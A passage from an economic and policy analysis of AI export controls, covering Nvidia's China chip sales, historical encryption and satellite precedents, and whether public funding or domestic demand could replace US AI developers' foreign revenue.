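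In the year to January 2026, Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers fell by $5.4 billion, much less than the $72.1 billion rise in its revenue from American customers. The next table covers only data-centre chips shipped to China.

| Quarter ending | Data-centre chips sold to China | Nvidia's total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion | $44.1 billion |
| April 2026 | None | $81.6 billion |
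| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | $115.8 billion |
| January 2027 (forecast) | None | About $130 billion |

By October 2026, Nvidia was taking in more than the $4.5 billion H20 charge every four days. For the quarter to April 2026, it had forecast total sales of $78 billion, assuming no revenue from AI chips in China, and it exceeded that forecast.

Nvidia grew elsewhere despite the controls, but it might have grown even faster with full access to China. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, valued the Chinese market at $50 billion. But Nvidia's main difficulty in these years was making enough chips, so a chip it could not sell in China could often go to an American customer. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations used this to argue against exports. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* reports him saying that selling more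 chips to China "means fewer Nvidia chips for U.S. firms".

### What Nvidia's lobbying achieved

Huang argued that American companies should compete in China so that Chinese developers would keep building on American technology. In April 2026 he said that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He reasoned that if Chinese companies had to use Huawei's chips, they would improve those chips and their software, and later sell both abroad.

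In July 2025, shortly after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the administration said it would allow H20 chip sales to China again. It granted licences the following month, but Nvidia earned only about $60 million under them. In December, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. The Commerce Department changed its licensing policy in January 2026, after months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

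Under the new policy, outside laboratories had to test the chips, and Nvidia could not sell China more than half the volume it sold to American customers, as Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates* (2026) explains. Nvidia also had to certify that it had enough chips for American buyers. Washington was therefore willing to allow foreign sales mainly where they would not compete with domestic ones. Nvidia still could not sell China its more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips.

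Neither decision is good evidence that lost sales restrained the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the H20 decision to negotiations over Chinese rare-earth magnets, in which China had leverage as a supplier. The H200 decision followed a summit between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping. Huang's lobbying probably helped, but the administration also wanted to preserve its trade truce with China.

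Huang had more success against the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which threatened sales around the world. Besides introducing the control on trained parameters, the rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. According to Morrison Foerster, companies and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. A new president might have dropped his predecessor's rule anyway. Still, this is probably the best example in the chip dispute of commercial and allied pressure working together, and it concerned sales to friendly countries rather than to a rival.

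### The government takes a share

In August 2025 the Trump administration asked Nvidia for 15% of the proceeds from its H20 sales to China, and asked its competitor AMD for the same share. Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had not yet published a regulation requiring the payment (Fortune, 2025). The plan was legally awkward because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and export-control law bars the government from charging fees for licence applications.

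Under the H200 arrangement, the government instead collected the money through a 25% tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia says its licence required them to pass through the United States for inspection before going to China. The government charged the tariff when the chips arrived in the United States, so it was legally a tax on imports.

A share of the proceeds gives the Treasury its own reason to want the sales to continue. The table below shows the Treasury's income from $100 of chip sales to China, based on Nvidia's gross margin of about 75% and the 16.5% tax rate it reported for the first half of its fiscal year. The calculation assumes that Nvidia bears the tariff and leaves out its other operating costs.

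| Treasury income per $100 of sales | Without the tariff | With the tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff | $0 | $25.00 |
| Tax on Nvidia's profit | $12.40 | $8.25 |
| Total | $12.40 | $33.25 |

The tariff would more than double what the Treasury earns from each sale. But if Nvidia could sell the chips to an American customer instead, the Treasury would still collect $12.40 after a ban and lose only about $21. On the $2.4 billion of chips Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October 2026, the tariff would have raised at most $600 million. That is roughly what the federal government collects in an hour, and it could hardly outweigh a serious security concern.

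Revenue sharing could even make officials less restrained in other disputes. Once companies accept having to pay for permission to export, officials can threaten new restrictions to collect more. Foreign customers may then face higher prices with no assurance that sales will continue.

### China's refusal to buy

Washington's approval did little to help Nvidia because Beijing did not want Chinese companies to rely on its chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. The US government also approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but AsiaOne reports that around 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because China had withheld permission for large imports.

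After eight months in which American licences had produced almost no deliveries, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for China's own chip industry than keep relying on better American hardware.

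Chinese buyers gave up a better product before they had an equal substitute. The Chinese government could impose this choice on all of them at once, so it avoided the coordination problem that a boycott by several countries would face. It had also seen the US government withdraw permission for H20 sales without warning. But once the Chinese government had closed most of the market, the US government had less to lose by tightening its own controls.

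On 17 November 2026, Kress announced Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. She had become interim chief executive the week before, when Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said the board understood how national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

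### The November 2026 rule as a test

The day before Kress spoke, the government had released its rule on chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. The rule requires a licence when the computing power at a single data centre, or a linked group of them, exceeds that of roughly 760 H200 chips. This threshold is far below the 100,000-chip sites that the European Union plans to build, so the rule also covers much smaller projects.

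It could also affect much of Nvidia's remaining Chinese business. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia shipped no Hopper data-centre chips to China, but customers headquartered in China paid it about $4.6 billion. Some of that was for other products, such as graphics cards, but part was probably for equipment that Chinese companies installed or rented abroad.

The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year, Technopolis News reports. That would be 10–14% of the company's annualised data-centre sales in its latest quarter, and about two to two and a half times Anthropic's annualised revenue from all foreign customers in October. If officials expected a loss close to this size, they accepted a much larger one than in the June order.

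Kress expected the real effect to be small, saying that the backlog of orders for newer chips would protect Nvidia's total revenue. In the terms used for developers, Nvidia had high sensitivity to the rule but low vulnerability, because other customers were waiting. The rule therefore shows that the government will put tens of billions of dollars of foreign sales at risk when it expects the company to replace them, but not what it would do if the loss were lasting.

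Nvidia's access to the president did not prevent the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, which suggests the Commerce Department, Nvidia's usual regulator, had lost some control over the policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just criticised Commerce for acting too late against Megaspeed.

Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). If he was right, this is an example of restraint. But the feared consequence was a diplomatic crisis with a country that could retaliate in many ways, and Nvidia's lost revenue was at most a small part of it.

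By early December, Nvidia had no plans for further H200 shipments, and the ban on its most advanced chips remained. Members of Congress were seeking tougher controls, including congressional review of licences for advanced AI chips.

### Why the disputes ended differently

| | Encryption | Satellites | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign share of revenue | About half of packaged software | Uncertain; the US government was the largest customer | 41% of Nvidia's revenue before the H20 ban, 19% from China |
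| Substitutes abroad | Many, some of them free | European satellites, some with American parts | Chinese chips, generally weaker and in short supply |
| Danger that officials saw | Criminals and foreign governments could hide their communications | China could improve its missiles | China could improve its AI and its armed forces |
| Industry's access to decision-makers | A majority of the House, along with court cases | Limited until the Pentagon supported reform | Direct access to the president |
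| Outcome | Government removed most limits | Government reopened sales to allies, not China | Government eased limits, then tightened them |
| Time | About 8 years from the 40-bit agreement | Over 15 years | Over 3 years until the H200 policy, which produced sales for less than a year |

Software companies and Nvidia both earned a large part of their income abroad, but only the software companies won lasting relief, so the foreign share of revenue does not explain these outcomes well. The security threat from software exports was also less concentrated. Most of the software companies' foreign customers lived in friendly countries, and officials could loosen the rules for all but embargoed states. Nvidia and the satellite manufacturers wanted to sell to China, the country that worried officials most.

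Export controls were harder to justify when foreign buyers could get substitutes. Anyone could copy encryption software at almost no cost, so by 1999 the US government could not keep strong encryption from determined foreigners. Satellites and advanced chips are harder to copy because making them requires specialised factories. Foreign manufacturers still began to replace American satellites, but Congress kept the export controls on them for years afterwards, partly because changing the controls required a new law.

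The industries also differed in how easily they could replace lost sales. Losing a customer in Germany did not give Netscape more copies of its browser to sell in America, because it could already supply every American who wanted one. A satellite manufacturer could look for other orders, but there were few after the telecommunications boom ended. Nvidia could sell the same chip to another buyer within weeks. Its lasting loss was the smallest of the three relative to its size, which helps explain why the government could keep tightening the controls on chips.

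While computing power is scarce, an AI developer cut off from foreign customers can use the freed chips to serve others, so its position is closer to Nvidia's than to Netscape's. If computing power became plentiful, its position would be more like Netscape's, and almost every lost foreign sale would be a lasting loss.

### How much three cases can prove

These cases show that large foreign sales do not always keep a government from imposing controls, and that Washington can let an industry lose foreign business for more than a decade. In each dispute, companies had more success getting controls changed than preventing them, and the changes usually came after the security benefit had begun to look smaller.

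Three cases are too few to separate the effects of foreign revenue share, the availability of foreign substitutes, perceived danger and companies' political access, since all four vary together. If officials had seen encryption as a greater danger, they might have kept the controls even though foreign products were available. All three cases are also from the United States, and a government with a smaller home market might have relaxed its controls sooner.

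A more serious problem with choosing famous disputes is that there may be no public record when officials drop an idea early because it would cost exporters too much. Such decisions would be the clearest examples of restraint, and a study of controls the government imposed would miss all of them. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule is publicly known only because the Biden administration published it before leaving office. Foreign revenue may therefore prevent more controls than these cases suggest, although nobody can say how many.

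### Selling a product and selling access

Customers usually own a chip or satellite once they buy it, while those who pay for access to a closed model continue to depend on its developer. Suppose one foreign bank buys $100 million of chips that will last four years, and another pays $25 million a year for access to a model. After one year, the US government bans further sales to both.

| | Bank that bought chips | Bank that pays for access |
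|---|---|---|
| American company has already received | $100 million | $25 million |
| Bank can still use | Three more years of computing | Nothing |
| American company loses from the original purchase | Nothing | $75 million over three years |

The American company loses more revenue if it cuts off the second bank, which buys access instead of chips, so a government that cares about that revenue has more reason to hesitate. But the cutoff also hurts the second bank more, because it loses its service at once.

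Hosted models also change when officials have to decide. The United States cannot control a satellite once China has it, so Congress had to judge the danger before the sale and chose a strict rule for all buyers. With a hosted model, officials can allow sales and stop them later if they see a threat, as the order against Anthropic showed. The developer can also watch for misuse and cut off one customer without closing a whole country. This may lead governments to permit more foreign sales while giving each customer less assurance that access will last.

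Encryption is a better precedent for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the US could not take PGP back once people abroad had copied it. A control on a closed model could remain effective longer than the limits on key length did, as long as nobody steals the model or trains a competing model on its answers.

Exporting AI chips may become more like selling remote access. Tang reports that senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track AI chips after export, and many foreign companies already rent chips in distant data centres instead of owning them.

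## Whether state funding could replace foreign revenue

The US government could afford to replace what its AI developers earn abroad. Anthropic's foreign sales equal about 2% of the Pentagon's 2026 budget. But the government now pays frontier developers only a small fraction of that amount, and in November 2026 the bill meant to fund a large increase was failing in Congress. Chinese developers earn so little abroad that Beijing could replace all of it with funds it has already announced.

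### The sum to replace

Anthropic would earn about $22.6 billion a year abroad if its revenue continued at the third-quarter pace and a third of it were foreign, as in 2025. The more recent foreign share of 29.4% would give $19.9 billion, so using the older share slightly raises the amount the state would have to pay to replace foreign revenue.

Estimating the main American developers' total foreign revenue requires more assumptions, because OpenAI does not publish the foreign share of its revenue and Google does not report Gemini's revenue separately.

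| Developer | Annual revenue | Foreign share | Foreign revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $67.8 billion (third-quarter rate) | One-third | $22.6 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion (third-quarter rate) | 30–60% (assumed) | $12–24 billion |
| Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok | $10–30 billion (assumed) | 50% (assumed) | $5–15 billion |
| Total | | | $40–62 billion |

The revenue figures for Anthropic and OpenAI total $108 billion, slightly more than the roughly $100 billion that Brookhart and colleagues gave for the two companies in July. The last row is little better than a guess. The table leaves out Amazon and Microsoft because they mostly resell other companies' models, so including them would count some sales twice.

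The state would have to replace only 60% to 90% of the lost revenue, since a developer saves the other 10% to 40% by not serving the customers. Anthropic would need $14–20 billion a year. With total foreign revenue of $50 billion, the whole group would need $30–45 billion.

Foreign revenue also grows too quickly for government budgets to keep up. According to Sacra, Anthropic's revenue was $4.731 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A subsidy set in April from that quarter's figures would have covered little more than 25% of the lost revenue by the third quarter.

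### What the US government pays for AI now

In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, or $800 million in total (CDAO, 2025). Civilian agencies paid almost nothing at first, because in August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to the federal government for $1 per agency for a year, hoping to win paying customers later.

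The Pentagon has since widened its use of commercial models. In May 2026 it signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to run AI on its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). In August it added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI portal, which already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

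The portal serves about three million military and civilian staff. A $20 monthly subscription for each of them would cost $720 million a year. To reach $22.6 billion, the Pentagon would have to spend about $7,500 per person, which would make sense only if AI agents were doing a large part of its work.

The Energy Department's main AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up research by using AI and the national laboratories' supercomputers. The department announced more than $320 million for it that December and signed cooperation agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Much of the money went to laboratories and universities.

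The Pentagon asked for far more for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $58.5 billion for AI and linked command systems. That includes $46.0 billion for the AI Arsenal, a programme of government-owned computing that the Pentagon would pay for over several years.

| Public money | Amount | Compared with Anthropic's foreign sales of $22.6 billion |
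|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, announced December 2025 | $0.32 billion | 1% |
| Ceilings of the four 2025 defence contracts | $0.8 billion | 4% |
| Pentagon AI request for 2027, without the AI Arsenal | $12.5 billion | 55% |
| AI Arsenal request | $46.0 billion | 2 times |
| Whole Pentagon budget, 2026 | $1,009 billion | 45 times |

Little of the money for the Pentagon's proposed AI Arsenal would reach frontier developers directly. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan to build secure data centres and equip them with chips, so most of the money would go to builders and chip companies. The request also includes $6.8 billion for putting AI into military systems, but the Pentagon would spend part of that on tools it develops itself.

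### Compared with the Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion in 2008 dollars over five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Adjusted for inflation since 2008, that is roughly equal to a year and a half of Anthropic's foreign sales.

Comparing shares of gross domestic product (GDP) is fairer, because the American economy is much larger now. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of GDP in their most expensive year. The Senate's proposed 2027 defence budget of $1.07 trillion is 3.22% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $33 trillion.

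| | Share of GDP | Amount in today's economy |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project or Apollo, peak year | 0.4% | About $133 billion |
| Foreign revenue of the main American developers | 0.15% | About $50 billion |
| Anthropic's foreign revenue | 0.07% | $22.6 billion |

The United States has therefore spent more than twice as much, relative to its economy, on a single project that it considered vital, and it kept paying for years. Dreier, who compiled the figures for The Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, estimates that the whole lunar effort cost $28.0 billion in the dollars of the time. The same share of the 2020 economy would be $717 billion, an average of $51 billion a year over 14 years.

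Apollo's costs fell once engineers had finished most of the development, as The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* explains. A subsidy for AI developers, by contrast, would have to continue for as long as the foreign markets stayed closed, and it would probably have to grow.

### Six ways to pay a developer

The quickest method is for government agencies to buy more AI services, which they can order within weeks under existing contracts if they have the money. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that the Pentagon mostly buys such software from its operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training and repairs. The war with Iran had drained those accounts by the summer, and an $87.6 billion emergency request in June included no dedicated money for AI software. Lackey's company sells AI planning software to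 the military and would benefit from such funding, but software does compete with flight hours for the same money.

The government would replace only part of Anthropic's lost foreign revenue by renting the chips that foreign customers no longer used. If serving those customers takes compute worth 15% of their payments, renting it at cost would bring Anthropic $3.4 billion of the $22.6 billion it would lose. To replace the full amount, the government would have to buy as much AI as all of Anthropic's foreign customers now buy, at normal prices.

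Officials can also promise to buy later. In July 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed the rare-earth company MP Materials a minimum price for ten years and agreed to buy the magnets from its planned factory. A similar promise could help an AI developer borrow more cheaply, but the developer would receive no government money until it delivered the service. Agencies generally cannot promise money that Congress has not appropriated, so a large commitment needs special authority. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* warns that multi-year contracts tie up a growing share of the budget and suit only mature products. Frontier models change every few months, so they are poor candidates for such contracts.

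A loan brings in cash immediately, but the developer has to repay it. A guarantee, under which the government promises to repay a private lender if the developer can't, brings in no cash itself. A guarantee that cut the interest rate on a $36 billion chip lease by two percentage points would save the developer $720 million a year, about 3% of Anthropic's foreign sales. Loans and guarantees both cost the government little at first, because federal budget rules count mainly the expected loss. If officials expect to lose a tenth of what they lend, $2.3 billion of appropriations can support $23 billion of loans. The Pentagon asked for $20.2 billion for its Office of Strategic Capital, which uses loans and guarantees to attract private investors.

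Loan guarantees have already proved politically awkward. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee the company's borrowing for chips, but soon withdrew the idea after heavy criticism. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for the industry.

The government could buy shares instead. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants that Congress had already funded. A company never has to repay the cash it raises by selling new shares, but its existing shareholders then own a smaller part of it. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Sacra gives for Anthropic, $22.6 billion would buy about 1.5% of the company. The Pentagon also requested $1.0 billion for a new National Security Investment Fund, less than a twentieth of that $22.6 billion.

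Tax relief would do little for a company that makes small profits or none. Rijo reports that Anthropic made a profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 before returning to a loss. Even if it earned that much every quarter, abolishing the 21% federal corporate tax would save it only about $0.8 billion a year. Congress could create a credit that pays cash to companies that owe no tax, but that would in effect be a subsidy.

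A developer could lower its costs if it were allowed to train models on government computers. But the AI Arsenal's data centres are for classified work and will take years to build. In a crisis, the government could act sooner by taking over some of a developer's chip leases.

| Method | Who must approve | How soon it could help | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | An agency, with money from Congress | Weeks under existing contracts | Replaces cash, less the cost of service |
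| Advance commitments | Congress, for long or large contracts | Months to sign, longer to pay | Lowers the cost of capital until delivery |
| Loans and guarantees | An agency, within limits set by Congress | Months | Loans bring cash that it must repay; guarantees lower interest |
| Shares | An agency with suitable funds, otherwise Congress | Weeks if the funds exist | Replaces cash, dilutes shareholders |
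| Tax relief | Congress | Usually a year or more | Small unless it pays cash |
| Public compute | Congress | Years for new data centres | Lowers costs |

Only government purchases of the developers' products or shares would directly replace lost income without adding debt, and the government has set aside far too little money for either. Loans could support the developers until Congress acted.

### China's larger toolbox and smaller problem

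China's central and local governments support AI through national investment funds, state banks, local subsidies and their own purchases. The main announcements show the scale of this support, though they cover much more than model developers.

| Source | Sum announced | Use |
|---|---|---|
| National AI industry fund, January 2025 | 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) | Shares in AI companies |
| Third national chip fund, May 2024 | 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) | Shares in chip and equipment makers |
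| National venture fund, March 2025 | About 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) over 20 years | AI and other new technologies, with local and private money |
| Bank of China, January 2025 | 1 trillion yuan over five years | Loans and other finance for the AI supply chain |
| Shanghai vouchers, July 2025 | 600 million yuan (about $84 million) | Part of companies' computing bills |

Adding these sums together would overstate state funding, because the chip fund put money into the AI fund and some of the totals include private money that officials only hope to attract. Several provinces have also cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips.

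Local governments can rescue or promote a single developer quickly. In March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu together invested about 1.8 billion yuan in Zhipu, more than nine times the company's revenue in the first half of the year. The state is also a customer, since Zhipu sells to public bodies.

The national AI fund alone could replace MiniMax's foreign sales for about 150 years at their 2025 level. Even if all Chinese developers together earned a hundred times as much abroad as MiniMax, the total would be less than a fifth of what Bank of China plans to provide each year. The threat of losing foreign revenue therefore gives Beijing almost no financial reason for restraint.

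Chips constrain Chinese developers more than money does. The Chinese government could give Moonshot enough money to double its computing power, but the company might not find enough good chips to buy. Foreign customers also provide benefits that government grants can't, such as reputation and experience with demanding users.

### Whether Congress would pay

The Pentagon's plan for the AI Arsenal relied on a $350 billion package that Republicans hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. By November 2026, the package was in serious trouble. *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) cites House Republicans who said it would fail without spending cuts elsewhere. The House had 16 session days left before Democrats took control in January.

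Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). Senators moved nearly $69 billion of it into the ordinary defence budget, but gave priority to missile defence, drones and munitions. Rogers's likely successor as chair was considering a $1 trillion cap on defence spending, according to *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026). Senate Majority Leader John Thune wanted to explore a deal with Democrats, so Congress could still approve some AI money.

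Even the AI programmes that the Pentagon called essential lacked secure funding. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reported that a $4.2 billion line for "sovereign" AI infrastructure depended entirely on the reconciliation bill. A subsidy for a company that had just raised more than $100 billion from investors would be harder to defend. Many voters would also ask why they should pay to replace sales that the president had chosen to forbid.

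The money would not arrive as soon as Congress approved it. Republicans passed a similar package in July 2025, and almost a year later the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the Pentagon had obligated only half of its share. Obligating money means committing it legally, for example by signing a contract, and payment often comes later. If a $22.6 billion fund moved at the same pace, Anthropic would receive less than $11.3 billion in the first year. Its reserves could easily cover the delay, but a developer with less cash might need a loan.

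### The conditions on public money

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence of what a developer risks when the state becomes a major customer. It began in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. Those terms conflicted with Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) sets out the sequence of events from the court's opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms, and it refused on the second day. On 3 March, he formally found that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

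Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington, ruling under a different law, voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses that the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling leaves other contractors unsure what else could count as a risk.

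Anthropic could afford to refuse because its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, about 4% of its 2025 revenue. Its total quarterly revenue more than tripled between the start of the year and the third quarter. The label put far more revenue at risk than the contract was worth, since other defence suppliers also had to stop using Claude for Pentagon work, but private customers at home and abroad kept the company growing.

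If the government replaced all of Anthropic's foreign sales, it would supply a third of the company's revenue. Refusing Hegseth's terms would then put $22.6 billion a year at risk, more than a hundred times the ceiling of the old contract. The company would have replaced thousands of foreign customers, few of whom could dictate terms alone, with one buyer that could. A developer that depends on the state is less able to turn down military work, so people abroad who worry about how the United States will use its AI should find this dependence more troubling than the subsidy itself.

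The Pentagon has already tried to influence how models behave. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports, based on documents released after a lawsuit, that officials wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Public money can also bring more scrutiny. A bipartisan Senate bill would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon more about their models (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

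### How an emergency could change the answer

Congress can move much faster when its members are frightened. In September 2008 the Treasury asked for $700 billion to rescue the financial system. The House rejected the plan on 29 September, share prices fell sharply the same day, and Congress passed a revised version on 3 October. In March 2020 it approved about $2.2 trillion of pandemic relief two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. That July, the government promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a vaccine that regulators had not yet authorised.

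Each of those sums except Pfizer's was far larger than the roughly $50 billion needed to replace the developers' foreign revenue. If Congress believed that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, or that an American developer's collapse would crash the stock market, it could probably appropriate the money within weeks.

Even a war has not always brought emergency funding quickly. The conflict with Iran began on 28 February 2026, and the White House waited until 24 June to send Congress its emergency request. In November, Rogers was still talking about the "hole in the defense budget" that Iran and Venezuela had left. Lost foreign sales would harm Anthropic slowly, and its large reserves would make it hard to persuade Congress that the company needed help at once.

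### Whether the restraint would disappear

State funding shifts the cost of lost sales from the developer to taxpayers. Replacing Anthropic's $22.6 billion in annual foreign revenue would cost about $170 a year per American household, and the government would probably borrow much of it. Few voters would notice that amount, but a developer and its shareholders would notice losing the full sum. State funding could therefore weaken political pressure against a ban.

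The effect of state funding on the government's calculation depends on *w*, the weight it gives each dollar that developers lose, and *t*, the weight it gives each public dollar it spends, including the political effort of getting it from Congress. If *w* is greater than *t*, the government would rather pay the developer than accept the loss, so *t* replaces *w* in its calculation. If *w* is lower, the government will let the developer bear the loss.

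As before, the table assumes a 50% chance that Anthropic loses all its foreign sales. It sets *t* at 1.3, which assumes that taxes and political bargaining add 30 cents to the cost of each dollar of state funding.

| Weight per dollar lost (*w*) | Expected cost without state funding | Expected cost with state funding available |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $2.3 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 1 | $11.3 billion | $11.3 billion |
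| 5 | $56.5 billion | $14.7 billion |
| 20 | $226 billion | $14.7 billion |

State funding makes no difference if a government hardly cares about its developers. It matters most if the government considers them vital, which is also when foreign revenue would otherwise restrain the government most. Such a government could act against foreign customers and pay to protect its developers from the consequences. If Congress refuses to pay, *t* is very high and foreign revenue still restrains the government, but an emergency lowers *t*.

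The table counts only financial losses, but there are others. A subsidy can't bring back a Brazilian bank that has switched to a Chinese model, or restore the influence that came with supplying it. If officials value such customers and influence, part of the restraint will remain however much they pay Anthropic.

Foreign customers might even gain from a law that required the government to compensate its developers for any sales it banned. In the table's first row, officials who give lost sales little weight expect a ban to cost only $2.3 billion. Having to compensate Anthropic in full would raise that cost to $14.7 billion.

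## Whether domestic demand could replace foreign revenue

A developer that lost its foreign customers could wait for domestic sales to replace the lost revenue. If Anthropic's domestic sales kept growing at their mid-2026 pace, they would make up for the loss of a third of its revenue in a little over three months. At slower growth rates, this would take one or two years, and some recent measures of American demand point to slower growth. Even after recovering, the company would only be back to its old size, while any competitor that kept its foreign customers would have moved ahead.

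### How long home sales take to regrow

Eastmoney reported that foreign customers provided about one-third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If Anthropic lost all of its foreign sales, about two-thirds of its revenue would remain, and domestic sales would have to grow to about 1.5 times their size to make up the loss.

If home sales grow by a fraction *g* each quarter, they are (1 + *g*)ⁿ times as large after *n* quarters. Setting this equal to 1/(1 − *s*) and taking logarithms gives

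*n* = ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln(1 + *g*).

The top of the fraction measures the growth that the developer needs, and the bottom measures how much of it one quarter supplies.

| Growth in home sales per quarter (*g*) | Quarters to regrow if *s* is one-third | Quarters to regrow if *s* is one-half |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | 1.05 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| 5% | 8.3 | 14.2 |

Anthropic's worldwide revenue grew by 47% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, and the top row assumes that domestic sales grew at the same rate. At that rate, and with the more recent foreign share of 29.4%, domestic sales would take 0.9 quarters to grow enough to replace foreign revenue. But growth had been 144% one quarter earlier, so one quarter's growth rate does not reliably predict the next.

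### Regaining the old level but not the old position

Suppose two developers each have annual revenue of $90 billion, a third of it from abroad, and both grow by 10% a quarter. If one then loses its foreign customers, it takes a little over a year to get back to $90 billion. By then, its competitor's annual revenue is $135 billion. Over the first four quarters, the competitor takes in about $35 billion more.

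The first developer stays a third smaller as long as the two grow at the same rate. To catch up, it has to grow faster than it would have without the ban. If the spare capacity let it grow by 12% a quarter instead of 10%, catching up would take more than five and a half years. Only this extra growth counts as replacing lost sales, because the developer would have had the rest anyway.

The formula therefore also measures a delay, because if a ban leaves the growth rate at home unchanged, the developer reaches every later revenue target *n* quarters late. Such a delay would be expensive for Anthropic, whose compute commitments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. If its annualized revenue grew by 10% a quarter from October's estimated $80 billion, it would reach $117 billion after one year, just as the larger payments begin. Without foreign customers, Anthropic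 would need almost two years to reach that level, but most of the payments would still be due on the original schedule.

How much the home government would mind losing market position abroad depends on who gains it. If Washington barred only Anthropic from selling abroad, OpenAI and Google could take over many of its foreign customers, and the United States would lose little. If it barred all American developers, the gains would go mainly to Chinese developers and to companies that host open-weight models.

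### How fast American demand is growing

Recent measures of demand imply very different waits for domestic demand to replace lost foreign revenue. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) tracked payments to nearly 20,000 AI businesses that use Stripe, a payments company. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) used spending by American customers of Ramp, which provides corporate cards. The table converts each growth rate to a quarterly rate and applies the formula to a loss of one third of revenue.

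| Measure | Period | Growth per quarter | Time to regrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | Second to third quarter of 2026 | 47% | 3 months |
| Anthropic's run-rate revenue, as Sacra estimates it | July to October | 23% | 6 months |
| Payments to AI businesses on Stripe | 13 weeks to 8 November | 16% | 8 months |
| Ramp customers' token spending with OpenAI | October | 6% | 20 months |
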